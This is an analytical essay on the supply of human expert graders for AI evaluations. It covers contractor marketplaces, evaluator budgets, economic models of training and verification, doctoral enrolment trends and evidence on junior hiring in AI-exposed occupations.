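Cancellations can affect thousands of people at once. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* describes Musen, a Mercor project in which contractors analysed videos for Meta's platforms. They expected it to run until December 2025, but Mercor ended it early and offered a similar project at lower pay. A worker on a different project told Business Insider that it also ended early and that its replacement paid $10 an hour less.

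Clients cause many of the interruptions. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost its work for Meta because of a data breach. According to 茄子, the breach was in March and Meta had still not resumed the work in July. Model developers provided about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year, so a decision at one of them can leave many contractors without work.

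Nobody knows how many people quit because of this. The stories come from individuals, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to reporters. Mercor has recruited fast enough to double its payments, so departures have not stopped it from growing.

The people who leave first may be the ones evaluators most want to keep. Someone with a good job and several offers has little reason to tolerate intermittent work, unlike someone who needs the income. Marketplaces can replace a general annotator or a typical accountant within days, but if an evaluation needs the same five specialists for each new model, losing two of them could delay the results by weeks.

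Evaluators could avoid some of this by paying specialists a retainer, a regular fee for being available whether or not there is work. Reserving half a day each month at $150 an hour would cost about $7,200 a year per specialist, which is cheap for a government but expensive for a university group that needs 50 specialists.

### Supply that layoffs create and then remove

Job losses can make experts look more plentiful than they will be later. The illustrative profession of 100,000 people from the first section supplies 200,000 grading hours a year.

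Suppose AI then displaces 10,000 of them. Half of these are qualified, and 60% of the qualified ones sign up with a marketplace. Those 3,000 people each work ten hours a week for 50 weeks, adding 1.5 million hours, while the 90,000 who kept their jobs supply 180,000. The total rises more than eightfold, to 1.68 million hours, although the profession has shrunk.

The increase is temporary unless employers keep laying people off. Some of the displaced people will find other careers. Others will stay on the marketplace but fall behind on new laws, treatments or software until they can no longer judge current work reliably. Once neither group is grading, the profession will supply 180,000 hours, a tenth less than before the layoffs. If the profession eventually shrinks by half, it will supply 100,000 hours.

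All these numbers are invented, and the result depends most on how many hours displaced people want to work. But the example shows why a marketplace can have plenty of applicants while the supply of future experts is falling. The effect would be stronger if employers also stopped hiring beginners, since fewer people would gain the experience that marketplaces now pay for.

Displacement could also leave some people available for much longer. A lawyer who moves from drafting contracts to supervising AI-written ones still practises law and sees real cases. They might grade better than before, as long as they can still reach a verdict without the model's help.

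Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as start-ups and large companies buy more evaluation and training. These customers will often want people who know a company's ordinary work, such as claims handling or bookkeeping. These customers would compete with independent evaluators for accountants and lawyers, but probably much less for string theorists.

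### Missing experts and missing investment

An occupation can lack evaluations because it has too few experts, or because nobody has paid its experts to write any. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* makes it possible to compare these two explanations. Mercor used an AI model to match the 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of jobs, to the prompts in 29 benchmarks. It counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered.

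By that standard, the benchmarks cover 208 occupations and 924 tasks. They cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations and 5 of 7 in law, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

A shortage of people can't explain most of these gaps. The United States has millions of nurses and teachers. Mercor found that the benchmarks are more likely to cover occupations with higher total wages, and that they cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks. Court clerks are much easier to find than lawyers who specialise in an obscure area of federal law. Developers and benchmark builders apparently started with the work that is worth the most money.

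Filling the gaps would be affordable at marketplace rates. If each prompt takes ten hours to write and check, five prompts for each of the 715 uncovered occupations would take about 36,000 hours. At $91 an hour, that would cost $3.3 million, which is less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day. Five prompts for every uncovered task would take about 894,000 hours and cost $81 million, or 20 days of Mercor's payments. That cost would rise to $244 million if each prompt took 30 hours, as the TasteVal tasks did.

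These sums leave out the marketplace's share and the cost of grading the models' output. They also cover tasks that an AI agent on a computer can't attempt, such as repairing a roof, so an organiser would not need to write all of them.

The map probably understates how much evaluation exists. Mercor left out benchmarks that the best models have saturated, required most to have at least 25 public tasks, and included only those where a model carries out work rather than answering questions. GPQA would be excluded because it is saturated and consists of questions. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks for each family of jobs, to stop software engineering from dominating the list. It calls the results provisional and acknowledges that any incomplete list will make coverage look lower than it is.

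The map is also too coarse to show which fields have few experts. O*NET treats a large part of a science as a single occupation, so a few prompts on ordinary laboratory work would count as covering a scientist whose specialism has 200 members and no evaluations. The benchmarks cover only 15 of 60 science occupations, but that may be because Mercor preferred economically valuable tasks to academically difficult ones. Most of the gaps reflect a lack of investment rather than a lack of experts.

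### What independent evaluators can pay

AI developers can afford almost any rate that a marketplace charges, but independent evaluators have smaller budgets. METR seems to have paid about $60 an hour for its original human baselines, which is two thirds of Mercor's current average. The rate in a METR researcher's later estimate, more than $300 an hour, would be competitive for nearly any profession.

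Government evaluators mostly hire permanent staff, and civil service rules limit what they can pay. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, advertised technical jobs in 2025 at up to about £145,000 a year. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work inside NIST, the federal standards agency. The top salary on the main federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. Over a working year of 1,760 hours, both maximum salaries come to about $110 an hour.

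| Payer or type of work | Approximate hourly pay |
|---|---|
| METR's original baselines | $60 |
| Mercor's average contractor | $91 |
| Top of the UK institute's advertised range, 2025 | $110 |
| Top of the main US federal scale, 2025 | $110 |
| Well-paid marketplace experts | $150 or more |
| Civil rights attorneys, highest advertised rate | $400 |

The salaries come with pensions and paid leave, so they are worth more than the table shows. Public evaluators can therefore match what an average marketplace contractor earns, but not what the most sought-after contractors earn. Competing for AI researchers is harder, because leading developers often pay experienced researchers several times the civil service maximum.

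Government AI bodies have mixed hiring records. By 2025 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff, recruited in about two years. The EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, had more than 125 employees, but many of them worked on policy and law rather than testing. The US body, CAISI, was much smaller, and a government-wide hiring freeze there lasted for much of 2025. The British record shows that a government can attract skilled people when it pays above its normal scale and hires quickly.

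None of these bodies needs to employ a specialist in every field, because an institute can buy ten hours of a virologist's time when it needs them. Contractors receive about two thirds of what Mercor's clients pay, so an hour at the average rate would cost the client about $137. The 99,000 hours in the GDPval example would cost $13.5 million, or around £10 million, which is about 15% of the £66 million a year that has been available to the UK institute. That is a large expense for the institute, but a government that wanted the work done could pay for it.

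Esposito and Zhang recommend publicly funded evaluation institutes with their own programmes to recruit and pay elite experts. The proposal would bring business to companies like micro1, but it also addresses conflicts of interest, which higher pay alone would not solve. Marketplaces often keep the client's name from contractors, so a lawyer might improve a developer's model in the spring and grade it for a regulator in the autumn without knowing that both jobs involved the same developer. Since the regulator could not rely on the lawyer to declare the conflict, it would need the marketplace to disclose the contractor's past clients, or a panel of experts who had agreed not to work for developers. Such a panel might be easy to fill with accountants, but in a field of 200 people, a few developer contracts could rule out most candidates.

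## Economic models of a shortage of human judgment

Marketplace pay indicates how hard it is to hire experts today. The supply in 2036 also depends on how many people gain experience before then, and demand depends on how much of the judging AI can take over. Several economists have formally modeled these changes. Their models mostly use assumed values rather than estimates, so they are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for making numerical forecasts.

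### Why the hardest items matter most

Esposito and Zhang treat a benchmark score as an AI model's true quality plus a systematic bias and some random noise. The noise grows as the benchmark's validity falls. They define validity as the weighted sum of each item's power to separate the leading AI models:

**Power of an item = φ(difficulty − frontier capability) × (1 − exposure)**

φ is highest when an item's difficulty matches the capability of the best models. It is lower for easier or harder items, because an item that all the leading models solve, or all fail, can't be used to tell them apart. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become, for instance because it appeared in training data. An item with an exposure of 0.8 keeps a fifth of its power.

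Suppose a benchmark has five unexposed items of equal weight, with difficulties from 1 to 5. An item's power is 1 at the frontier, 1/2 one step away, 1/16 two steps away, and 1/512 three steps away.

| Frontier capability | Combined power of the five items | Noise, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.13 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.4 times |
| 7 | 0.06 | 33 times |

When the frontier is at 3, the two hardest items supply about a quarter of the benchmark's power. At 5 they supply 96%, and at 7 the benchmark is nearly useless until somebody writes harder items. This follows from the shape of φ and matches how quickly real evaluations have saturated.

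### The assumed cost curve

To get from there to a shortage of experts, Esposito and Zhang also assume that better human authors produce harder items and that cost rises ever faster with difficulty. They conclude that the cost of keeping a benchmark useful rises ever faster as AI improves, but this only restates the second assumption with frontier capability in place of difficulty.

The assumption about how cost rises with difficulty makes a large difference. If an item of difficulty 3 costs $1,000 and each further step doubles the cost, an item of difficulty 7 costs $16,000. If each step instead adds $1,000, it costs $5,000. The rest of their argument works equally well with either assumption.

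The shape of the curve also depends on the unit of difficulty. If an item's cost is proportional to the hours the task takes a person, cost is a straight line when plotted against hours, but an ever steeper curve when plotted against the number of times those hours have doubled. The claim that cost rises "ever faster" with difficulty therefore has a definite meaning only if it specifies the scale.

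The premise that only an elite can write hard enough questions is plausible for short exam questions, where difficulty has to come from insight. But a task can also be hard because it is long. An ordinary accountant could assign a month-long reconciliation of a company's books that current AI models fail, although somebody would still have to check the answer. Questions written by AI would weaken the premise further.

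Esposito and Zhang cite micro1's higher pay for harder tasks as evidence for the cost curve. Those figures compare different tasks at about the same time, so they can't show how the cost of a useful item changes as the frontier moves.

The model includes the cost of writing items but not of marking answers, which was the larger recurring expense in GDPval. It also takes access to elite evaluators as given, so it can't show whether their number will grow or shrink.

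### Why private builders spend too little

The argument that builders underinvest because others benefit without paying doesn't depend on either of those assumptions. Esposito and Zhang call the builder's own share of the benefit α. A builder stops spending when another dollar would bring it less than a dollar in return, even if society as a whole would gain much more.

The shortfall can be large. In a simple case where a benchmark's value grows with the square root of spending, a company that captures a share α of that value spends α² times the socially optimal amount. If the optimal amount is $1 million, a company that captures half the value spends $250,000, and one that captures a fifth spends $40,000. Nobody has measured α, so the real gap could be much smaller or larger.

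Overall demand for experts can be high even when too little is spent on public benchmarks. Esposito and Zhang observe that companies respond to weak benchmarks by paying people to review AI output privately, with each company separately solving much the same problem. Ten companies might hire cardiologists to check ten similar systems when one shared evaluation would serve most of them. Some of the current demand for experts may therefore be duplication that better-funded public evaluations would remove.

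Keeping items secret would also save expert time. In Esposito and Zhang's account, a benchmark loses part of its validity each period, and new items restore it. If secrecy cut the annual loss from 60% to 40%, experts would have a third less to replace to keep validity level. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend hiding live items while publishing how the benchmark's builders choose evaluators and test for leaks. Secrecy can't stop saturation, though, because a better AI model will solve items it has never seen.

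### The cost of checking AI's work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the supply of judgment itself. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They argue that checking AI's work will limit the economy more than producing it, and they give the cost of checking as:

**Cost of verification = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience**

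Feedback delay is the time it takes to learn from the outcome whether the work was right. A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment can take years to succeed or fail. Experience reduces the cost of judging the work because an expert can often predict the outcome. If the wage and the delay stay the same, halving experience doubles the cost.

In this model, a company can safely give a task to AI when the AI is cheaper than a person and the company can afford to verify its work. If the AI is cheaper but the company can't afford verification, it has an incentive to use the work unchecked. Catalini and colleagues expect this to become more common, because computing power lowers the cost of doing tasks while human time limits how much work can be checked.

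Catalini and colleagues charge for the whole delay, even though nobody pays an expert by the hour to wait ten years, because they say the expert remains liable for the outcome throughout. That reasoning fits an auditor or an engineer who signs off a bridge. A benchmark grader rarely carries such liability and is mostly paid for the hours spent reading, so the formula probably overstates the cost of grading. Long delays instead hurt evaluation by leaving organisers without a reliable answer key.

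Another problem is that Catalini and colleagues hold the wage fixed to get their main result, that a loss of experience makes verification more expensive. In an extension, they let wages rise faster than experience. For example, an expert with twice the experience might earn 2.3 times as much, which makes each verification 15% more expensive. A loss of experience would then make verification cheaper. One could combine the two versions by letting wages rise when experts become scarce, but the formula has no separate term for scarcity.

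### The missing junior loop

Experience has to come from somewhere, and Catalini and colleagues describe its growth with this equation, in simplified notation:

**dS/dt = δ·E^γ·(P + σV)^(1−γ) − d·S**

*S* is the stock of experience, and dS/dt is how fast it changes. *E* is time in education, *P* is practice on the job and *V* is simulated practice, such as a mock trial. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well simulation substitutes for real work. A high γ means a field depends more on theory than on practice. The constant δ sets the overall rate of learning, and *d* is the share of experience lost each year.

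In the "missing junior loop", AI takes over the routine work that juniors used to learn from. Juniors then get less practice, fewer people become experienced, and the economy loses its ability to check AI as AI does more of the work.

Suppose γ is 0.5, there is no simulated practice, and juniors' practice on the job falls by 75%, from 20 hours a week to 5. The inflow of experience is then multiplied by the square root of 0.25, so it halves. Restoring it takes 15 hours' worth of real practice, and the simulated hours needed for that depend on σ:

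| Value of a simulated hour, compared with an hour on the job (σ) | Simulated practice needed per week |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 hours |
| 0.5 | 30 hours |
| 0.25 | 60 hours |

Good simulation could fill the gap, but poor simulation would take more than a full working week to do so. Bringing the inflow back to only 75% of its old level would take less, the equivalent of 6.25 real hours. Education alone could also make up the whole loss, but juniors would need four times as much of it.

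The damage also varies by field. The same cut in hands-on practice reduces the inflow to 33% of its former level when γ is 0.2, but only to 76% when γ is 0.8. Catalini and colleagues give entrepreneurship as an example of a practical field and theoretical physics as an example of a theoretical one. If they are right, some of the fields with few experts that evaluators worry about most are less exposed to the missing junior loop than law or business.

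The stock of experience shrinks much more slowly than the inflow of new experience, because experienced people keep most of what they know. If the inflow halves at once and experience fades by 3% a year, the stock is 13% lower after ten years. At a fixed wage, that raises the cost of verification by 15%. If experience fades by 10% a year, as it might in a field where methods change quickly, the stock is 32% lower and the cost 46% higher. In both cases the stock keeps falling towards half its original size, so much of the loss would come after 2036.

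These results depend on the form of the equation. Catalini and colleagues base their proofs on a simpler version in which practice adds to experience in direct proportion. In that version, a 75% cut in practice with nothing to replace it eventually reduces the stock of experience by 75% instead of 50%.

Both versions also assume that checking AI's work uses experience but teaches people nothing. Yet a junior lawyer who reviews AI drafts and sees a partner's corrections probably learns something. If the 15 lost hours went into checking, and an hour of checking taught half as much as an hour of practice, the inflow would fall by 21% instead of 50%. The missing junior loop is therefore much weaker if checking is good training.

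Catalini and colleagues argue that simulated practice brings people up to the frontier of knowledge but not past it, because AI can also learn any task that a simulation can reproduce perfectly. This limit matters less for graders than it may seem, because a simulation of tasks that AI has mastered can still teach someone to spot errors, just as pilots practise in simulators for flights that an autopilot mostly handles.

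### The codifier's curse

Experts face a different problem, which Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. When an expert scores an answer or corrects an error, they also create training data. In their model, the knowledge available to AI grows through ordinary research and, separately, in proportion to the hours experts spend on verification. Each hour of checking therefore makes the expert's own work cheaper to automate.

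Experts as a group might earn more if they withheld this data, but an expert who refuses alone usually achieves little because a competitor will take the job. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect most experts to sell their knowledge while it still pays well.

In evaluation, the curse both reduces and increases the need for people. Experts' scores and corrections help developers build AI graders, which reduces the demand for human graders. They also help train stronger AI models, which saturate evaluations sooner and create more work for people who write test items. The economic model doesn't show which effect is larger.

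The assumption that someone else will take the job is weakest in a small field, because a dozen specialists might agree to withhold their knowledge where thousands of accountants could not. The people who wrote First Proof's problems had already agreed to stay away from AI companies for a time, although they did so to remain independent rather than to raise their pay.

### Who pays for training

Catalini and colleagues assume that practice on the job falls as AI improves. That depends partly on whether employers still gain from training juniors. Many juniors can't pay for training, so in exchange for it they do routine work for less than it is worth. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano on Silicon Continent, gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI does that review, the firm loses the income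 that paid for the training. The firm also has little reason to cover the cost itself, since a rival can hire the associate afterwards.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, show that AI can also have the opposite effect. It takes over basic tasks, but it also makes a fully trained person more productive. As Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), AI raises both the floor and the ceiling of an apprenticeship, and the outcome depends on which rises faster. The two economists summarise this with a ratio:

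**Expertise leverage ratio = value of a trained person's work with AI ÷ value of AI's work alone**

If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), the apprenticeship is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, this is no longer guaranteed. Seniors have less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it altogether. A later version of *Training in the Age of AI* replaces AI's output in the ratio with the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. The two outputs should be similar.

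Suppose AI alone does legal work worth $100,000 a year, and a trained lawyer using AI does work worth $300,000. The ratio is 3, so training is safe. If the value of AI's work rises to $150,000 and the lawyer's stays the same, the ratio drops to 2 and training is no longer guaranteed to be safe. The lawyer's work would have to be worth about $408,000 to restore that guarantee.

This bargain matters most in professions that bill clients for juniors' work. Grants and teaching pay for much of a physicist's doctoral training, so whether that training continues depends more on public budgets. But a professor who gives routine calculations to AI may still want fewer students.

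Governments that wanted more experts could pay for professional training too, even if it became unprofitable in the way Garicano and Rayo describe. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore refunds employers up to 90% of wage costs for certified training.

### Learning from weaker mentors

Even if every novice keeps a job, the next generation of experts could be less skilled. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which novices acquire the skill of the expert they work beside. The best experts each train several novices, which spreads their methods. When AI takes over some of the novices' tasks, those experts need fewer novices, and the others train under weaker experts.

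Expert skill grows from one period to the next by this factor:

**Growth factor = (novices per working expert)^θ**

The exponent θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the others. In Ide's illustrative case, θ is 0.5 and the discount rate implies that each period lasts about ten years. Automation reduces the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2, so skill grows by about 10% per period instead of 30%.

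In the model, output rises by 68% at first, because machines are more productive than novices and the displaced novices help other experts to produce. After ten years, though, experts are 16% less skilled than they would have been without automation. Output falls below its path without automation only after about thirty years. Someone who tracked only output or the number of junior jobs would therefore see no problem in 2036.

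This would matter a great deal for evaluation, because frontier work needs the most skilled judges. Some evidence for the mechanism comes from outside AI. Ide cites research showing that economists who finished their doctorates in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions, which had lasting effects on their research output.

The result can also reverse if AI saves leading experts enough supervision time to run more projects. With two projects of 1.2 novices each, an expert would train 2.4 people, and skill would grow by 55% per period. Ide thinks early hiring data fit a loss of junior positions better than this expansion, but the data don't show who the affected juniors went on to work for.

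### The case for abundant evaluation

All of this assumes that judgment has to come mainly from people. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) asks what would happen if machine evaluation became very cheap. Jev is an AI model from TypeSafe AI that returns decisions with probabilities instead of written answers. Its name refers to William Stanley Jevons, the economist who observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption.

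Hill suggests that evaluation could follow the same pattern. A company that used to check 10% of its transactions might check all of them, against more criteria and at more stages. Hill presents this as a hypothesis that would fail if, for example, organisations had little use for more evaluation, or if the cost of preparing evidence and reviewing doubtful cases outweighed the savings.

Cheap evaluation could reduce or increase the need for human graders. Suppose people used to mark 1,000 of 10,000 answers. AI graders now mark all 10,000 and refer 5% to people, who mark only 500. But if low prices lead organisers to evaluate 100,000 answers, people mark 5,000, five times the original number.

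Catalini and colleagues also expect AI checking to become almost free, but they object that an AI grader may share the blind spots of the AI model it checks. They represent this with a penalty that they assume is much greater than one. Since the two papers agree on cost, the main question is how often the grader's errors coincide with the model's.

Hill cites work by Kohli, who tested nine leading AI graders and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. If independent graders each accepted a wrong answer 10% of the time, nine would all accept it once in a billion cases, while two would both accept it once in a hundred. Kohli's graders judged whether one statement follows from another, so the figure may differ for a medical plan or a physics calculation. The result still suggests that adding more AI graders is a poor substitute for a different source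 of judgment.

Hill also points out that choosing the right criteria can still be expensive when applying them is cheap. An AI grader could check a thousand research proposals against a rubric that rewards the wrong qualities. With AI graders, people might do much less marking but still have to write and revise the rubrics, which takes far fewer hours than marking but probably more experience.

### What to measure

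Evaluation organisers and researchers could measure most of the quantities on which these accounts disagree.

| Quantity | Result that would suggest a shortage | Result that would suggest abundance |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours per item that still separates the best AI models | Rises with each generation of models | Stays level or falls |
| Sound, hard items from less experienced authors | Very few | Nearly as many as from leading experts |
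| Accuracy of graders who trained by simulation or by checking AI's work | Well below that of graders who trained on the job | About the same |
| Juniors working with each leading expert | Falls | Stays level or rises |
| Wrong answers that AI graders accept and experts reject | Common, and mostly the same for every AI grader | Rare, or different for each AI grader |
| Total human hours as AI grading spreads | Rise with the number of answers | Fall despite more answers |

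The first measure, expert hours per item, is the easiest to collect because organisers only need to record working time. The few existing figures suggest a rise, from about two hours per GPQA question to about 30 per TasteVal task. But TasteVal's tasks are much longer than multiple-choice questions, so length alone could explain the increase. To test Esposito and Zhang's premise, organisers would also have to record each author's experience and compare items of similar length.

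## How many new experts will be trained by 2036

Almost everyone who will have ten years' experience in 2036 has already entered their field. A fall in recruitment now will therefore reduce their number only slightly in 2036, but much more in later years.

A fall in the number of people entering a field takes years to have its full effect on the number of experienced people. In a simple example, people work in a field for 30 years, and the same number enter each year until 2023, when the annual intake halves and stays at that level. At the start of 2036, the people with at least ten years' experience are those who entered from 2006 to 2025. Three of those 20 intakes are half the usual size, so the experienced group is smaller by 1.5 intakes out of 20, or 7.5%. At the start of 2046, 13 of the 20 relevant intakes are half-size, and the loss is 32.5%.

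| Minimum experience | Fall by 2036 | Fall by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 7.5% | 32.5% |
| Four years | 17% | 37% |
| None | 22% | 38% |

GDPval accepted graders with at least four years' experience. That group shrinks faster than the group with at least ten years because more of its members entered their professions after 2023, but it is still the larger group in 2036.

Early exits reduce the number of experts sooner because they remove people who are already experienced. If careers in this example also shortened from 30 years to 25, the field would lose its five oldest intakes, and the number of people with ten years' experience would be 32.5% lower in 2036 instead of 2046. People who change careers in mid-life have the same effect on the field they leave, but they can add to the number of experts in the field they join if their old experience counts there, as a programmer's might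 in cybersecurity.

### Doctorates in the United States

No large field's intake has halved yet. American universities awarded 58,131 research doctorates in 2024, slightly more than in 2023, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. NCSES is the statistics centre of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research. Trends differ among the fields that evaluators draw on most.

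| Field | Doctorates in 2024 | Change from 2023 | Share earned by temporary visa holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | about 11,000 | −2% | 54% |
| Computer and information sciences | 2,982 | +11% | 61% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 2,093 | −3% | 51% |

Most of these people started their doctorates around 2018 or 2019, so the table doesn't show how students or universities have reacted to AI or to recent politics. Enrolment figures reflect such changes sooner. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) reports that 9.9% fewer students began full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health in 2025 than in 2024. The number of new students on temporary visas fell by 3,841, or 16.2%, according to *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026). The number of new students who were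 US citizens or permanent residents fell by 4.4%.

The 2025 intake of 46,264 was down from 2024, which had the largest intake since at least 2017, but it was close to the 46,525 who started in 2019. The pandemic caused a deeper fall, to about 41,200 in 2020, and the intake recovered within a year.

A quick recovery is less likely this time, because universities are short of predictable funding as well as foreign applicants. Professors pay many doctoral students out of research grants, and a doctorate takes five or six years. *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？* (周, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, had terminated 1,392 grants with about $539 million unspent, although some later resumed. The Trump administration also proposed cutting the NSF's budget by about 55% for 2027. The NSF's budget fell by only 0.9% in 2026, but universities that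 fear the proposed cut may still hesitate to promise students six years of support.

Admissions for autumn 2026 fell further. *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* (Miller and Smith) reports that 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students than a year earlier. International applications fell by 21%. Domestic applications rose by 3%, but the universities still admitted fewer domestic students. Miller and Smith work for the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for research funding. The University of Arizona points out that the figures count offers, not the students who enrolled. A university that expects a larger share of its offers to be accepted can make fewer and still fill its places.

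Trends in doctoral training differ by field. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) found that 55% of doctoral programmes in physics and astronomy made fewer offers to international students for autumn 2026, while similar shares made more, fewer and about the same number of offers to Americans. The Computing Research Association (CRA)'s *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports record output of computing doctorates but projects that falling admissions will reduce it in the early 2030s. Biomedical enrolment rose in autumn 2025 despite the turmoil over grants (Wosen, *Enrollment in biomedical degree programs rose last fall despite funding turmoil*).

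Total doctoral enrolment in science, engineering and health also reached a record of about 315,100 in 2025. This is only weakly reassuring, because the total still includes the large intakes of 2023 and 2024, and some students are staying longer. Miller and Smith describe doctoral students who lost their grants, had to start new projects and will finish more than a year late. Supporting them for longer uses money that would have paid for new students.

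In a pessimistic scenario, the national intake fell by 10% in 2025 and by another 15% in 2026, and never recovers. If each intake graduates after six years, the first smaller class would graduate in 2031. At the start of 2036, there would be about 3.5% fewer people within 30 years of their doctorate than if the intake had stayed at its 2024 level. The number with ten years' experience since their doctorate would be unchanged.

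### Small specialisms and other countries

Percentages of a national total can mislead in a field with few experts. If the 2,093 mathematics and statistics doctorates were spread evenly over 100 specialisms, each would gain about 21 a year. Most of those graduates leave research. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) uses a rough estimate that 30% of people with mathematics doctorates get a permanent academic post, based on how many later supervise doctoral students. At that rate, each specialism would gain about six permanent academics a year.

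A specialism of 200 people with 30-year careers needs about seven entrants a year to stay the same size. With one fewer entrant a year, it would be only 5% smaller after ten years. But with so few entrants, closing one research group that trains two or three people a year would shrink the specialism more than a 10% fall in national enrolment would.

Other countries train many of the people who could fill such gaps. NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* counts 53,000 science and engineering doctorates in China in 2022, 45,000 in the United States in 2023, and far fewer in every other country. Some of the students American universities have lost are probably studying elsewhere. The Business Standard's *Hard times for PhD degrees in US* reports that international graduate enrolment rose 5% in Europe and 3% in both Britain and Asia while it fell in the United States. Those figures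 include master's students, so they don't show how many more doctorates Europe will produce.

For most evaluations, where a grader trained doesn't matter. A mathematician in Bonn can referee a proof for an American organiser as well as one in Boston can. The exceptions are evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, where a government may accept only its own citizens or those of close allies. Chinese doctorates would do little to relieve a shortage of graders for those evaluations.

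### Young workers in exposed occupations

In most professions, people become experts on the job, so the number of future experts depends on whether employers hire beginners. The most closely watched evidence on this is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The paper follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over.

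Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. It grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues turn these two changes into a single gap:

**Gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%**

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap for young people was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in about a year. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported 13%, but it used a different calculation.

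The gap came from hiring rather than layoffs, since the rate at which young people left their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Employment of young people fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, but there was no such pattern where people mostly work through tasks with it. That fits the missing junior loop that Catalini and colleagues describe.

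Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not estimate how much of the gap AI caused. They test several other explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, then adjusting for other differences between them.

| Adjustment | Gap at ages 22–25 | Gap at ages 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 5% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18% | 6% |
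| Working from home | 15% | 7% |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 4% |

With all three adjustments, chance could explain the gap in either age group. The adjustment for the share of graduates matters most, but it is hard to interpret. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI, and that part of the gap should be removed. But AI may threaten graduates' work because it has the knowledge that degree courses teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

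### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and economists including Iscenko and Curto Millet have asked whether higher borrowing costs explain the fall in junior hiring. The table is evidence against this, because the gap is still 18% after adjusting for interest rates. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates from changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries, so their measure could miss the effect of the 2022 rises on office work.

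Earlier over-hiring explains more of the decline in young people's employment. During the pandemic, their employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, but the other 17 took young workers' relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level, which the end of a boom would not do by itself. The gap is also about the same size when computing occupations are excluded, so it is not just a correction in software hiring.

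A general slowdown in hiring could produce a similar pattern, because when employers stop recruiting, people already in work keep their jobs while those looking for a first job can't find one. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so they depend more on hiring people aged 22 or over. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree.

More seriously, the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 13% in the payroll records but only about 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The survey estimate's margin of error includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than the typical American employer, so the payroll figures may exaggerate what has happened to young workers overall. However, the survey comparison ends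 in 2024, before much of the widening.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses another government survey, with data up to September 2026. It takes the difference between exposed and other jobs for young workers and subtracts the same difference for older workers. The estimate for young workers in exposed jobs is again negative. This method removes anything that affects exposed jobs at every age, but the result is only relative, so the number of young people in those jobs may not have fallen.

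Other economists compare employers instead of occupations. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises two such studies with different results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in firms that adopted AI, mainly through slower hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes over time in Denmark and concluded that AI adoption was not the main cause of the fall in early-career employment there.

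Neither design conclusively shows how AI affects junior hiring. Firms that adopt AI may already have been reorganising, which would make AI look more harmful than it is. If firms without AI also stop hiring juniors because they expect to adopt it soon, comparing the two groups will miss that part of the effect.

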